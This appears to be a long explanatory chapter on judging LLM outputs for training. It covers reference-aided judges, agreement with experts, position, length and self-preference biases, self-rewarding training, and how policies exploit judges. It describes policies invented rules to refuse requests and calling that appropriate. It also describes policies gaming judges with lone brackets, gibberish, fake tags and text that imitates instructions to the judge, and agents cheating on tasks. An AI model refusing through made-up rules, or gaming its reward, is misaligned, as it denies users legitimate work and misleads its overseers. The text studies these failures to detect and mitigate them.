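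The HealthBench gains are more interesting, because a vote is impossible there. But more than half of the full gain remained without the pseudo-reference. When the frozen Llama model wrote its criteria from the question alone, training still raised the score from 0.29 to 0.34. GPT-4o also marked the responses in both training and testing, so some of the improvement could reflect what GPT-4o tends to accept, even though the criteria were different. The method needs no human labels, but it relies on a judge much stronger than the models it trains.

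### Being right when the majority is wrong

Unlike a vote, a combined response can take a correct step from one sample and a correct conclusion from another. Jayalath and colleagues give an example from MATH-500. The function F(z) = (z + i)/(z − i) is applied 2,002 times, starting from z = 1/137 + i. Applying F three times returns the starting value, so 2,002 applications have the same effect as one, and the whole problem comes down to a single division:

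$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{137}+2i}{\tfrac{1}{137}}=1+274i$$

All eight of Gemma's samples for the problem were wrong. One, for instance, had an extra 137 in the denominator. The combined response avoided these errors and gave the right answer.

Such cases are uncommon. On MATH-500, Qwen's combined answer differed from the majority on 4.8% of questions and was right on 86.3% of those, so it corrected the vote on about 4.1% of all questions. Gemma's differed on 7.4% and was right on 81.5% of those, so it corrected the vote on about 6.0%. Even if the vote was right every time Gemma's differing answer was wrong, the net gain should be about 4.7 percentage points. But the paper's accuracy table shows a gain of only one point, from 74% to 75%. The disagreement rates are averages over seven runs, so chance may explain part of the mismatch, but the size of Gemma's gain is uncertain.

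On about 1% of questions, the combined answer was right although all eight samples were wrong. This alone is weak evidence of combining, because a ninth sample would sometimes be right too. If each sample has a 10% chance of being right, all eight are wrong 43% of the time, and a ninth still has a 10% chance. A better test varied how many samples Qwen read. When it read one, its new response was right 80% of the time, compared with 79% for the sample itself. When it read eight, its response was right 85% of the time, compared with 81% for the majority vote, so the other samples seem to help.

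Like voting, the method depends on disagreement among the samples, so it helps little when all eight repeat the same misconception. Training also makes the samples more alike. By the end of training, the combined responses were hardly better than the policy's own, and the gains stopped at that point.

### References as an aid to judges

A reference can also help a model that compares responses directly. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 open models choose the better response in each of 1,385 pairs with known human preferences. GPT-4o wrote most of the references.

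| What the judge received | Average agreement with people |
|---|---|
| A basic prompt | 72.3% |
| More detailed instructions | 73.7% |
| A basic prompt and a reference | 74.0% |
| Detailed instructions on using a reference, and the reference | 79.1% |

The reference and the instructions each had little effect alone, and weak judges gained most from having both. When the judges had detailed instructions, adding the reference raised Llama-3-8B's score from 72.3% to 77.5%, but it raised Llama-3.1-70B's only from 85.6% to 85.9% and lowered Qwen2.5-14B's from 83.3% to 82.4%. Weak judges probably benefit because the reference supplies knowledge they lack.

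Better references may also help strong judges, but the evidence is limited. On a set of 319 deliberately misleading pairs, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.4% after an expert improved 23 of the references. Shi and colleagues chose those 23 from pairs that GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so its accuracy on them could only rise. References from a weaker model helped less. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on four of the five datasets was 83.2% without a reference, 83.4% with references from a 7-billion-parameter model and 85.6% with references from GPT-4o.

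A judge may not follow a reference it disagrees with. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced references with different answers and found that judges tended to rely on their own knowledge when it conflicted with the reference. This helps when the reference is wrong and the judge is right, but it defeats the purpose of the reference when the judge is wrong. Having the judge write its own reference carries a similar risk. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), judges that confidently answered a question wrongly then penalised correct responses.

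Shi and colleagues also used references in training. They first trained two models to imitate 60,000 responses from DeepSeek-V3. Each model then judged pairs of its own new responses, with or without DeepSeek-V3's response as a reference, and was trained to prefer the winners. The scores are from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks on which a strong model compares responses with GPT-4's.

| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
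|---|---|---|
| Before | 25.0 / 27.1 | 14.4 / 23.4 |
| Imitation | 53.9 / 42.2 | 48.8 / 56.5 |
| Imitation, then judging without references | 67.5 / 53.8 | 65.1 / 71.8 |
| Imitation, then judging with references | 73.1 / 58.7 | 70.0 / 74.1 |

Most of the improvement came from imitation and judging without references. Giving the judge references added another 2.3 to 5.6 points. Both models gained substantially on coding and mathematics, where a judge can check a response's facts and results against the reference. On creative tasks, Llama still gained considerably, but Qwen gained less. Shi and colleagues suggest that using a reference well is harder in open-ended tasks and requires more earlier training, since a good poem may have little in common with the reference poem.

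## Language models as judges

A judge is a language model that scores, compares or accepts responses. It can assess the letter to the landlord or the essay on the printing press, where voting helps little, because it doesn't need matching answers or a reference. But its verdict is only another model's opinion, so the judge's value depends on how often it is right and what kinds of mistakes it makes.

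### Scores, comparisons and panels

In the simplest arrangement, a judge reads one response and scores it, say from 1 to 10. This takes one call per response, but a small difference in quality may not change the score. A judge can also read two responses and choose the better one. This can pick up smaller differences, but comparing every pair takes more calls, because 8 responses form 28 pairs and 64 form 2,016. If there is a reference answer, the judge can accept or reject each response by comparing it with the reference. Several models can also judge the same response, with their verdicts combined by vote or average. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed a panel of different models instead of a single judge.

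In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. Six chatbots answered 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing and mathematics, and the judges compared the answers in pairs. On the first part, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time when neither declared a tie, while two people agreed 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, and guessing would give 33%. Zheng and colleagues counted a tie whenever GPT-4 changed its verdict after the two answers swapped places, so the 85% excludes those pairs.

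Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the two chatbots, from about 70% when they were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much better. A test with many lopsided pairs will therefore make almost any judge look reliable.

### Agreement with experts

Experts often disagree about open-ended work, so a judge's rate of agreement with them means little unless we also know how often they agree with each other. Recent studies report both rates for several kinds of judgement. In *GDPval* (2025), a set of professional tasks from OpenAI, experts and a GPT-5 judge compared a model's work with a professional's. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts and a judge compared research reports written by AI systems. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), two people and a judge accepted or rejected answers to questions about long chat histories.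 In *MKA* (2026), Singh, Yogin and colleagues divided each professional task into narrow pass-or-fail criteria.

| What the judge decides | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Which piece of professional work is better | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| Which research report is better | 68% | 58% |
| Whether to accept an answer (random sample) | 90.6% and 92.9% | 92.7% |
| Whether the work meets one criterion | 96.2% | 99.8% |

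Both people and judges agree more when the question is narrower, and a judge's disagreement with people may then be better evidence of the judge's errors. The three experts in Singh and colleagues' study almost never disagreed, so most of the judge's 3.8% disagreement is probably error. In *GDPval*, the experts disagreed 29% of the time, so a verdict that differs from one expert's may still be reasonable. The study of research reports used only ten pairs, and its 95% interval for the judge runs from 54% to 80%, which is too wide to show that the judge did better than an expert.

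High agreement on a random sample can also hide disagreement on difficult cases. In the chat-history study, the two human graders also marked answers outside the random sample. They agreed on only 14 of 24, and the judge agreed with the first grader on 12 of 21.

The choice of standard can change the result even more. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found that model judges agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. In one study, the same judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. If three experts split two to one on whether to accept an answer, either verdict will match at least one of them.

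Averaging the experts' scores also makes a judge look better compared with the experts. Suppose each rater's score is the true quality plus a random error that varies as much as quality does. Two experts' scores then have a correlation of 0.50 with each other, but an equally accurate judge's scores have a correlation of 0.58 with the experts' average, because averaging cancels some of the experts' errors. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support, warns about this effect. On one criterion, its two experts had an agreement of 0.40 with each other, while two judges had agreements of 0.63 and 0.65 with the experts' average, which doesn't show that the judges were better than the experts.

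Those last figures are values of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two raters agree on a share pₒ of cases and would agree on a share pₑ by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

In the random sample of chat-history answers, most answers got the same verdict, so chance would give about 64% agreement, and the observed 92.9% corresponds to a kappa of 0.805. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports kappas of 0.77 to 0.84 between its judges and the combined labels of five experts. Kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.91, so these judges did about as well as a typical expert, although being compared with combined labels gives them some advantage.

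### Position, length and self-preference

Some of a judge's errors follow a pattern. The easiest to detect is position bias, a preference for whichever response comes first or second. Zheng and colleagues showed three judges pairs of very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and favoured the first answer in 30%, while Claude-v1 was consistent in only 24%. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judges in five languages, found that its judges still favoured the first position in every language. In English, they gave the same verdict in both orders 60.3% of the time, chose whichever response came first 18.9% of the time, and whichever came second 2.2%.

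The standard correction for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the order reversed, and count a win only if the same response wins both times. This doubles the number of judgements and turns verdicts that change with the order into ties, which leaves unresolved which response is better. With many comparisons, randomising the order cancels the bias on average and needs only one judgement per pair.

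Length bias is harder to measure because a longer response may be better. Zheng and colleagues isolated it by taking 23 answers that contained a list and adding a reworded copy of the list, with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 in two. *PRIMEAPE* instead compares judges with people, who may also like long responses. On average, its judges favoured longer responses by 4.7 points more than people did. The difference was 11.3 points for GPT-4o-mini, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured longer responses slightly less than people did. One correction is to compare only responses of similar length. Another is the length-controlled win rate, which uses a statistical model to estimate how often a response would win if both were equally long.

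Judges also tend to favour their own responses. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from four companies answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. For an answer by model j, with J judges and rₖ as the rank that judge k gives it, the self-preference is

$$D_j=\frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k\neq j}r_k-r_j$$

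Self-preference is the difference between the rank a model gives its own answers and the rank the other judges give those same answers, so a model doesn't appear biased just because it writes good answers. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest self-preference, at 2.94 places. The other judges ranked its answers about 4.7 on average, and it ranked them about 1.7. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also put them first overall, and its self-preference was about one place.

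Ansari and colleagues had not finished collecting doctors' verdicts, so their data can't show directly whether the models overrated their own answers or the other judges underrated them. But it seems unlikely that each of the eight models was the only accurate judge of its own work. Hiding the names doesn't solve the problem, because the models favoured their own answers slightly more when the names were hidden. Removing the scoring criteria made almost no difference. The models may be responding to a familiar style, or to shared ideas about what makes a good answer.

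The usual correction is to use a judge from another company, as Singh and colleagues did when they had an OpenAI model grade Google's Gemini. A panel of judges reduces the bias. If GPT-5.6 Sol is one of eight judges, its 2.94-place bias towards itself moves its average rank by only 0.37 places. Models from the same company also favoured each other's answers as a group, so it is safer to exclude every judge made by the company whose model is being graded.

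Self-preference may matter less when the evidence is clear. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model and a GPT model judge whether AI agents had cheated on machine-learning tasks. The judges could see how each agent's solution performed on hidden data, where cheating gave no advantage. When an agent came from the judge's own model family, the rate of cheating verdicts shifted by 0.8 points for one judge and 2.5 for the other, in opposite directions, and neither shift was statistically distinguishable from zero.

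### Why false acceptances matter most on hard tasks

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The table shows what happens with 1,000 answers.

| Share of answers that are right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right | All verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 570 | 40 | 93% | 93% |
| 30% | 285 | 70 | 80% | 92% |
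| 10% | 95 | 90 | 51% | 91% |
| 2% | 19 | 98 | 16% | 90% |

The judge's error rates are the same in every row, and the share of its verdicts that are right hardly changes. But its acceptances become less reliable as right answers become rarer, as also happens when a model checks its own solutions. The judge accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, so its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 9.5, whatever those odds were. The odds rise from 1.5 to 14.25 when 60% of answers are right, and from 0.11 to 1.06 when 10% are. For 93% of its acceptances to be right in the 10% case, the judge would have to accept only about 0.7% of wrong answers.

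A high agreement rate on easy questions is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust the judge's acceptances on hard ones. The judge is also likely to err more often on hard questions, since it may not know the answer. In the third row, if it accepted 30% of wrong answers instead of 10%, only 26% of the answers it accepted would be right.

Early judges often accepted wrong answers. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials, even on some questions that it could solve by itself. When they told it to solve the problem before judging, it still failed in 6 trials, sometimes because it copied the error from the answer it was judging. When it solved the problem separately and then saw its own solution as a reference, it failed in 3. *JudgeBench* (2024) tested judges on difficult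 pairs in which one response was correct and the other wrong. GPT-4o chose the correct one 56.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Current models would do better on the same questions, but people also give them harder ones to judge.

Drawing more samples can make the problem worse. If a model never answers a question correctly and the judge accepts each wrong answer with an independent probability of 10%, the judge has an 81% chance of accepting at least one of 16 samples.

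A panel of judges would help a lot if its members made unrelated errors. With three judges like the one in the table, a majority would accept 99.3% of right answers and 2.8% of wrong ones. If 10% of all answers were right, 80% of the answers the panel accepted would be right, compared with 51% for one judge.

But different models often share a view. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had 26 models and three trained examiners mark the same 15 essay answers from the Thai bar exam. Where the marking rules left room for interpretation, the examiners split two to one between two coherent readings. Twenty-two models came close to the majority reading, and none scored consistently within the minority one. A panel of these models would look almost unanimous on a question that divides experts. Choosing judges by their agreement with the majority would also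 favour those that share its reading.

### A model judging its own responses

A model can also judge its own responses and train on those judgments. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama 2 70B. The model wrote several responses to each prompt and scored them on a five-point scale, giving one point for each criterion met, such as relevance or covering much of the question. The researchers then paired higher-scoring responses with lower-scoring ones for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other.

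After three rounds, the model beat several well-known systems of the time on AlpacaEval 2.0 and also became a better judge. However, according to *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), existing self-rewarding methods perform poorly in mathematics.

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the scores with comparisons and also trains the model in its role as judge. For each prompt, the model writes four responses and compares every pair four times, twice in each order, for 24 verdicts in all. A response's reward is the number of verdicts it wins divided by 24. A verdict counts only if the two responses differ in length by less than about 20%, and a win counts for slightly more if the winner is shorter.

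Suppose the four responses are equally long and the comparisons go as follows:

| Pair | Verdicts |
|---|---|
| A against B | 3–1 |
| A against C | 4–0 |
| A against D | 4–0 |
| B against C | 3–1 |
| B against D | 4–0 |
| C against D | 2–2 |

A wins 11 verdicts, B wins 8, C wins 3 and D wins 2. Their rewards are 0.46, 0.33, 0.13 and 0.08, and GRPO turns these into advantages of +1.36, +0.54, −0.82 and −1.09.

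Each verdict then gets a reward of its own:

$$R_{\text{judge}}=\text{sign}\big(R_{\text{winner}}-R_{\text{loser}}\big)$$

A verdict earns 1 if its winner ranks higher in the group than its loser and −1 if the winner ranks lower. In the example, 20 verdicts earn 1 and four earn −1, including the two for D over C. The model was evenly divided on that pair, but C ranks higher because it won once against B, so training teaches the model to prefer C.

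Ou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in this way and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0. The table gives length-controlled win rates for the full method and for versions with one part removed.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 52.4% |
| SERL | 59.9% |
| No reward for the judging role | 54.5% |
| No order swapping | 54.0% |
| No reward for the responses | 51.5% |

Much of the gain comes from rewarding consistent verdicts. Without order swapping, the judge began to favour the second response during training. The length rule kept the average summary near 600 tokens, but without it the average soon grew beyond 1,000.

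The judges for these results were other models rather than people. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's, with a win rate of 61.5%, but the trained model's stories were also 21% longer, and the test didn't correct for length.

Self-judging also carries a danger that an outside judge avoids, because training that changes the model's answers changes the judge too. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often Llama-3.1-8B's safety labels for its own answers matched GPT-5's. At first 84.8% matched, and three rounds of self-rewarding training raised answer quality, as scored by GPT-5, from 89.9% to 92.2%. When the researchers corrupted some of the labels so that only 72.1% matched, training lowered quality by 13.3 points.

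Nearly all of that loss came after the first round, when quality fell by another 12.8 points if the model kept judging itself but by only 0.1 if a frozen copy judged instead. The damage therefore came mainly from training the judge on its own mistakes. The wrong labels alone did little harm, which is consistent with the earlier finding that random errors in rewards largely cancel. The level of agreement needed for improvement varied with the model and the task, and measuring it requires an outside judge.

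### What consistency shows about a judge

If one response is better and a judge changes its verdict when the order of the responses is swapped, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. *PRIMEAPE*'s judges did this on 39.7% of English pairs, so, apart from true ties, at least about a fifth of their individual verdicts were wrong. A judge can also be consistent and wrong. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5%, but Zheng and colleagues chose not to rely on this, warning that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

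Suppose a judge always prefers whichever essay on the printing press names more historians, even if the historians are invented. It gives the same verdict whichever essay comes first and each time it repeats the comparison, and its verdicts form a consistent ranking. Under SERL, every verdict would receive a reward of 1, so every advantage would be zero and the reward for judging would not correct this bias.

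Training could make a judge worse if bias affects most of its verdicts but not all. In the example with 24 verdicts, the 20 consistent ones each have an advantage of +0.45 and the four inconsistent ones each have −2.24. If those four were the cases in which the judge detected that the historians were invented, training would discourage the correct verdicts. SERL's length rule guards against one known bias, but not this one.

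Agreement between judges has the same limit. Ou and colleagues support their results by showing that GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo gave similar verdicts on summaries. This makes it less likely that the results are specific to one model, but both models come from OpenAI and may share preferences.

The harm from a consistent bias also depends on how people use the verdicts. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared model graders with teaching assistants on student projects marked out of 100.

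| Grader | Average difference from the assistants' marks | Correlation with them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −48.1 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −41.2 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −10.2 | 0.69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −6.3 | 0.46 |

The graders used a slightly different marking scheme and didn't see a report of whether each project's code ran, which may explain some of the harshness. Even so, Opus ranked the projects more like the assistants did than any other grader. Haiku's marks were closest to the assistants' on average, but its ranking was the least similar. A grader that takes 41 points off every project doesn't change the ranking, and it doesn't affect GRPO, which subtracts the group's average. But if the pass mark were 50, that grader would fail a project that the assistants had given 90.

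## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy a judge

A judge's accuracy describes its verdicts on a fixed set of answers, but training changes the answers it has to judge. Suppose a judge's only error in 1,000 verdicts is to accept a response that consists of a single bracket. The judge is 99.9% accurate on that set, but under GRPO the bracket earns the same reward as a correct answer. Each time the policy produces the bracket on a question where most other samples fail, training makes the bracket more likely. If the policy ends up answering every question with a bracket, the same judge will be wrong every time.

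A judge's accuracy is still a rough guide to whether training with it will help. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training with judges of at most 81% accuracy made the policy worse, while training with judges of at least 92% accuracy improved it. But several judges that did well on ordinary answers have failed when models were trained to satisfy them.

### Accurate judges that failed in training

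Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a rule-based checker and a small judge that reconsidered the answers the checker had rejected. They first used an ordinary reasoning model as the judge, then a version of it fine-tuned for judging. On a test set of rejected answers, the fine-tuned judge accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49% before fine-tuning, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct.

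The fine-tuned judge nevertheless gave worse training results. After about 450 steps, the reward it gave jumped, while the reward from GPT-4o, which had access to the reference answers, later fell steeply. The policy had learned to write a single symbol or long meaningless text. The policy's best checkpoint averaged 55.6% on mathematics tests, compared with 57.3% for the policy trained with the ordinary model as judge and 55.0% with the rule-based checker alone.

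The ordinary model had a similar weakness, since it accepted 24% of symbol-only answers in a separate test. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit this weakness. A judge trained to give its verdict without written reasoning accepted almost none of these answers, and its reward stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout training.

All these judges could see a reference answer, so a reference doesn't prevent exploitation. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes how a collapsed training run with reference answers first revealed the problem. In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions until the judge accepted failed tasks. An extra check on style stopped this.

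*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied general requests without reference answers. The researchers treated the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the true standard, trained smaller judges to reproduce them, and then used those judges' scores as the reward for training policies. Judges that reasoned before scoring agreed with gpt-oss-120b only slightly more than judges that scored directly. But when policies were trained with direct-scoring judges, their reward kept rising while their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell, whereas both rose with reasoning judges.

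The second result was worse than it looked, because the policies had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage rule that forbade it, and declare the refusal appropriate. These responses received high scores from gpt-oss-120b as well as from the judge used in training. GPT-4.1 preferred one such policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, to Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. A user who asked for a letter and got an invented rule would notice the problem at once. A high score from a second, stronger judge is therefore weak evidence that training worked. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* likewise found that a stronger judge reduced exploitation without eliminating it.

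### How reward can rise while accuracy falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a judge that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. If p is the share of responses it accepts and q is the share of accepted responses that are wrong, the share of right answers is p(1 − q). Suppose training raises p from 50% to 70% and q from 10% to 40%. The average reward rises by 20 percentage points, but right answers fall from 45% to 42% of responses. In general, accuracy falls when

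$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt}>(1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

The left side is the accuracy lost as accepted responses shift towards wrong ones, and the right side is the accuracy gained from more acceptances.

How much accuracy suffers depends on how the rewarded behaviour changes the rest of the response. In the arithmetic experiment from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), accuracy fell almost to zero when the word "python" earned a reward, as the policy wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output. When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the policy put it in front of mostly sound working, and accuracy stopped improving at about 64%.

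They measure this difference with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses with some feature would have had under true rewards:

$$C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}A_k^{\text{true}}$$

The sum runs over the n responses that have the feature. In the earlier group of eight responses, two of them right, the advantages were +1.73 for right answers and −0.58 for wrong ones. A feature that appears in one right and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of +0.58, while a feature that appears only in wrong answers has −0.58. When the judge wrongly rewarded a common feature, training tended to stall if the feature's conditional advantage was positive and collapse if it was negative. Rare features with negative conditional advantages tended to disappear.

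Checkers with lower error rates sometimes did more damage. One flawed checker accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the correct number, and the policy's accuracy stalled. Another, which accepted only those on one side, made fewer errors at the start but gave worse results, probably because it rewarded the policy for consistently guessing on that side.

### Distance and gradient penalties

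Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested two ways to limit a policy's exploitation of its judge on GSM8K's word problems. The judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, received the problem, the correct answer and the policy's response, and scored the response's correctness from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the judge's score rose sharply, but accuracy on the test problems peaked early and then fell. The policy was adding unnecessary brackets and invented formatting tags.

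One remedy is the usual penalty for distance from the original model. The other penalises the size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the expected reward J changes with the policy's parameters φ:

$$\max_\phi\; J(\phi)-\gamma\,\big\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\big\|^2$$

The idea is that an exploit often depends on an odd detail, such as extra brackets, so a small change to the policy changes the reward a lot. Penalizing this steepness should steer training towards responses whose reward is less fragile. The method calculates the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance along it, recalculates the gradient on the same responses, and uses the difference to apply the penalty. This adds little time because generating responses takes up most of each training step.

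| Policy and source of reward | Before training | No penalty | Distance penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, rule-based checker | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, rule-based checker | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Both penalties prevented the larger model's collapse, and the gradient penalty worked better. It also helped with the rule-based checker, so only part of its benefit came from stopping the model from exploiting the judge. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the strength of either penalty for these runs, and they used a higher learning rate with the gradient penalty. A better-tuned distance penalty might therefore do better than it does in the table.

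A more basic limit is that a distance penalty restricts how far the policy can move but doesn't correct the reward, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. The earlier formula for majority votes shows how weak the restriction can be. With rewards of 1 and 0, the best policy under a penalty of strength β multiplies the odds of accepted responses by e^(1/β), which is about 485 million when β is 0.05. Suppose the starting policy never answers a question correctly, but once in a million samples it writes a bracket, which the judge accepts. The best policy would then write the bracket 99.8% of the time. The penalty may still help in a short run, because the policy first has to produce the bracket and then needs time to approach that optimum. Liu and colleagues found no benefit from a distance penalty and trained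 without one.

The gradient penalty fails in a different case. A judge may give high scores to essays that name many historians, even invented ones, almost regardless of wording. The reward then stays high under small changes to the policy, so the penalty does little to discourage such essays. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour such stable errors, though they did not observe this.

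### Which flaw a policy exploits first

A judge may have many flaws, and a developer would like to know before training which ones matter. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, start from the fact that GRPO can reinforce a flawed kind of response only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. If the policy draws N samples per step, produces the flawed kind with probability p, and the judge accepts it with probability a, the expected number of rewarded samples per step is

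$$\text{exposure}=N\,p\,a$$

Suppose each step has 256 samples. If the policy produces one kind of response 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of those responses, the exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or 3.1. If the policy produces another kind 4% of the time and the judge accepts 20% of those, the exposure is 2.0. The policy should exploit the first kind sooner, although it produces the second twice as often. A third kind that the judge accepts 90% of the time but the policy produces only 0.3% of the time has an exposure of 0.7.

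To test this, Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with seven judges, each of which compared the model's answer with a reference answer. They tracked 14 kinds of flawed response, including symbols or gibberish, unsupported claims that the answer is correct, text that imitates instructions to the judge, and opening phrases that introduce reasoning, with no reasoning after them.

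The policy rarely produced any of these kinds of flawed response by itself, so the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by flawed ones. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. The researchers rotated these shares across three versions of the policy, so the kinds it produced most often were not always those the judge accepted most often. Before training the policy to satisfy a judge, they measured how often it produced each kind and how often each judge accepted that kind.

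The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each. Twenty-four covered every combination of four judges, easy and hard problems, and the three versions of the policy. Nine more tested three other judges on hard problems, and three were controls without planted flaws. Lyu and colleagues counted a flaw as exploited when the share of wrong but accepted responses of that kind rose by at least five percentage points and stayed there for two evaluations in a row.

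In 12 main runs, the policy exploited at least one flaw, and the first flaw it exploited always had the highest exposure. In five of those runs, that flaw was neither the one the judge accepted most often nor the one the policy produced most often. Lyu and colleagues then made predictions for ten more runs. In six of them, they planted only two flaws, chosen so that the one with higher exposure scored lower on one of exposure's two factors. In the other four, they repeated an earlier run but used a rule to reject one kind of flawed response. The table shows how many times each measure identified the first flaw exploited.

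| Measure | 12 main runs | 6 runs with two planted flaws | 4 runs with one flaw blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| How often the judge accepts the flaw | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| How often the policy produces the flaw | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Exposure also helped predict when exploitation would begin. Lyu and colleagues fitted a line to their main runs that puts the start of exploitation at about step 90 for an exposure of 3.1 and about step 135 for an exposure of 2.0, though individual runs varied widely. Blocking the first flaw that the policy exploited delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, and the policy then exploited another.

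The experiment also helps to explain the earlier result from Huang and colleagues, because it tested both their fine-tuned judge and the ordinary model it was fine-tuned from. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% versus 93.3%), but it accepted a lone bracket on 63% of problems, while the ordinary model did so on 13%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the ordinary model in one.

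### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 21 runs with planted flaws and hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It exploited no flaws in the 12 runs with easy problems, which the model had solved five to seven times out of eight.

GRPO's scaling explains much of this difference. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight responses in a group, each accepted response has an advantage of

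$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Early in training, the more vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses on hard problems and 65% on easy ones, which gives accepted responses advantages of about 1.9 and 0.7. An accepted exploit therefore had a much stronger effect on hard problems, where few other responses earned a reward. The calculation differs slightly from the earlier examples because the training software divides by seven instead of eight when it calculates the variance.

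An exploit also has to compete with the policy's other responses. If the judge accepts it with probability a, its average advantage is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{a-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

For the flaw that the judge accepts 60% of the time, this is 1.0 on the hard problems and −0.1 on the easy ones, where an ordinary response does slightly better. For the flaw accepted 20% of the time, it is zero even on the hard problems, so although that flaw would earn two rewards per step on average, it would not initially become more common. When Lyu and colleagues included this effect, they could separate exploited flaws from unexploited ones slightly better than with exposure alone. However, their hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

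### What an audit before training can rule out

An audit like this can show that a known flaw is unlikely to take over early. Lyu and colleagues drew 4,000 samples from each policy on each type of problem. If a kind of response never appears in 4,000 samples, its true frequency is below about 0.075%, with 95% confidence. With 256 samples per step, its exposure is then at most 0.19, even if the judge always accepts it. No flaw with an exposure below 1.92 took over in the main runs.

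The three control runs without planted flaws showed no exploitation. Before fine-tuning, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 responses were of any of the 14 kinds. The experiment therefore shows which available flaw a policy exploits first, but not how often exploitation starts without planted flaws. The controls used one small model for 300 steps, so they don't show that ordinary training is safe. Huang and colleagues planted no flaws, and their larger policy began exploiting the judge after about 450 steps. Gupta and Joshi describe another study in which policies found a judge's flaws in five of ten runs on MATH and mostly ended up submitting empty answers.

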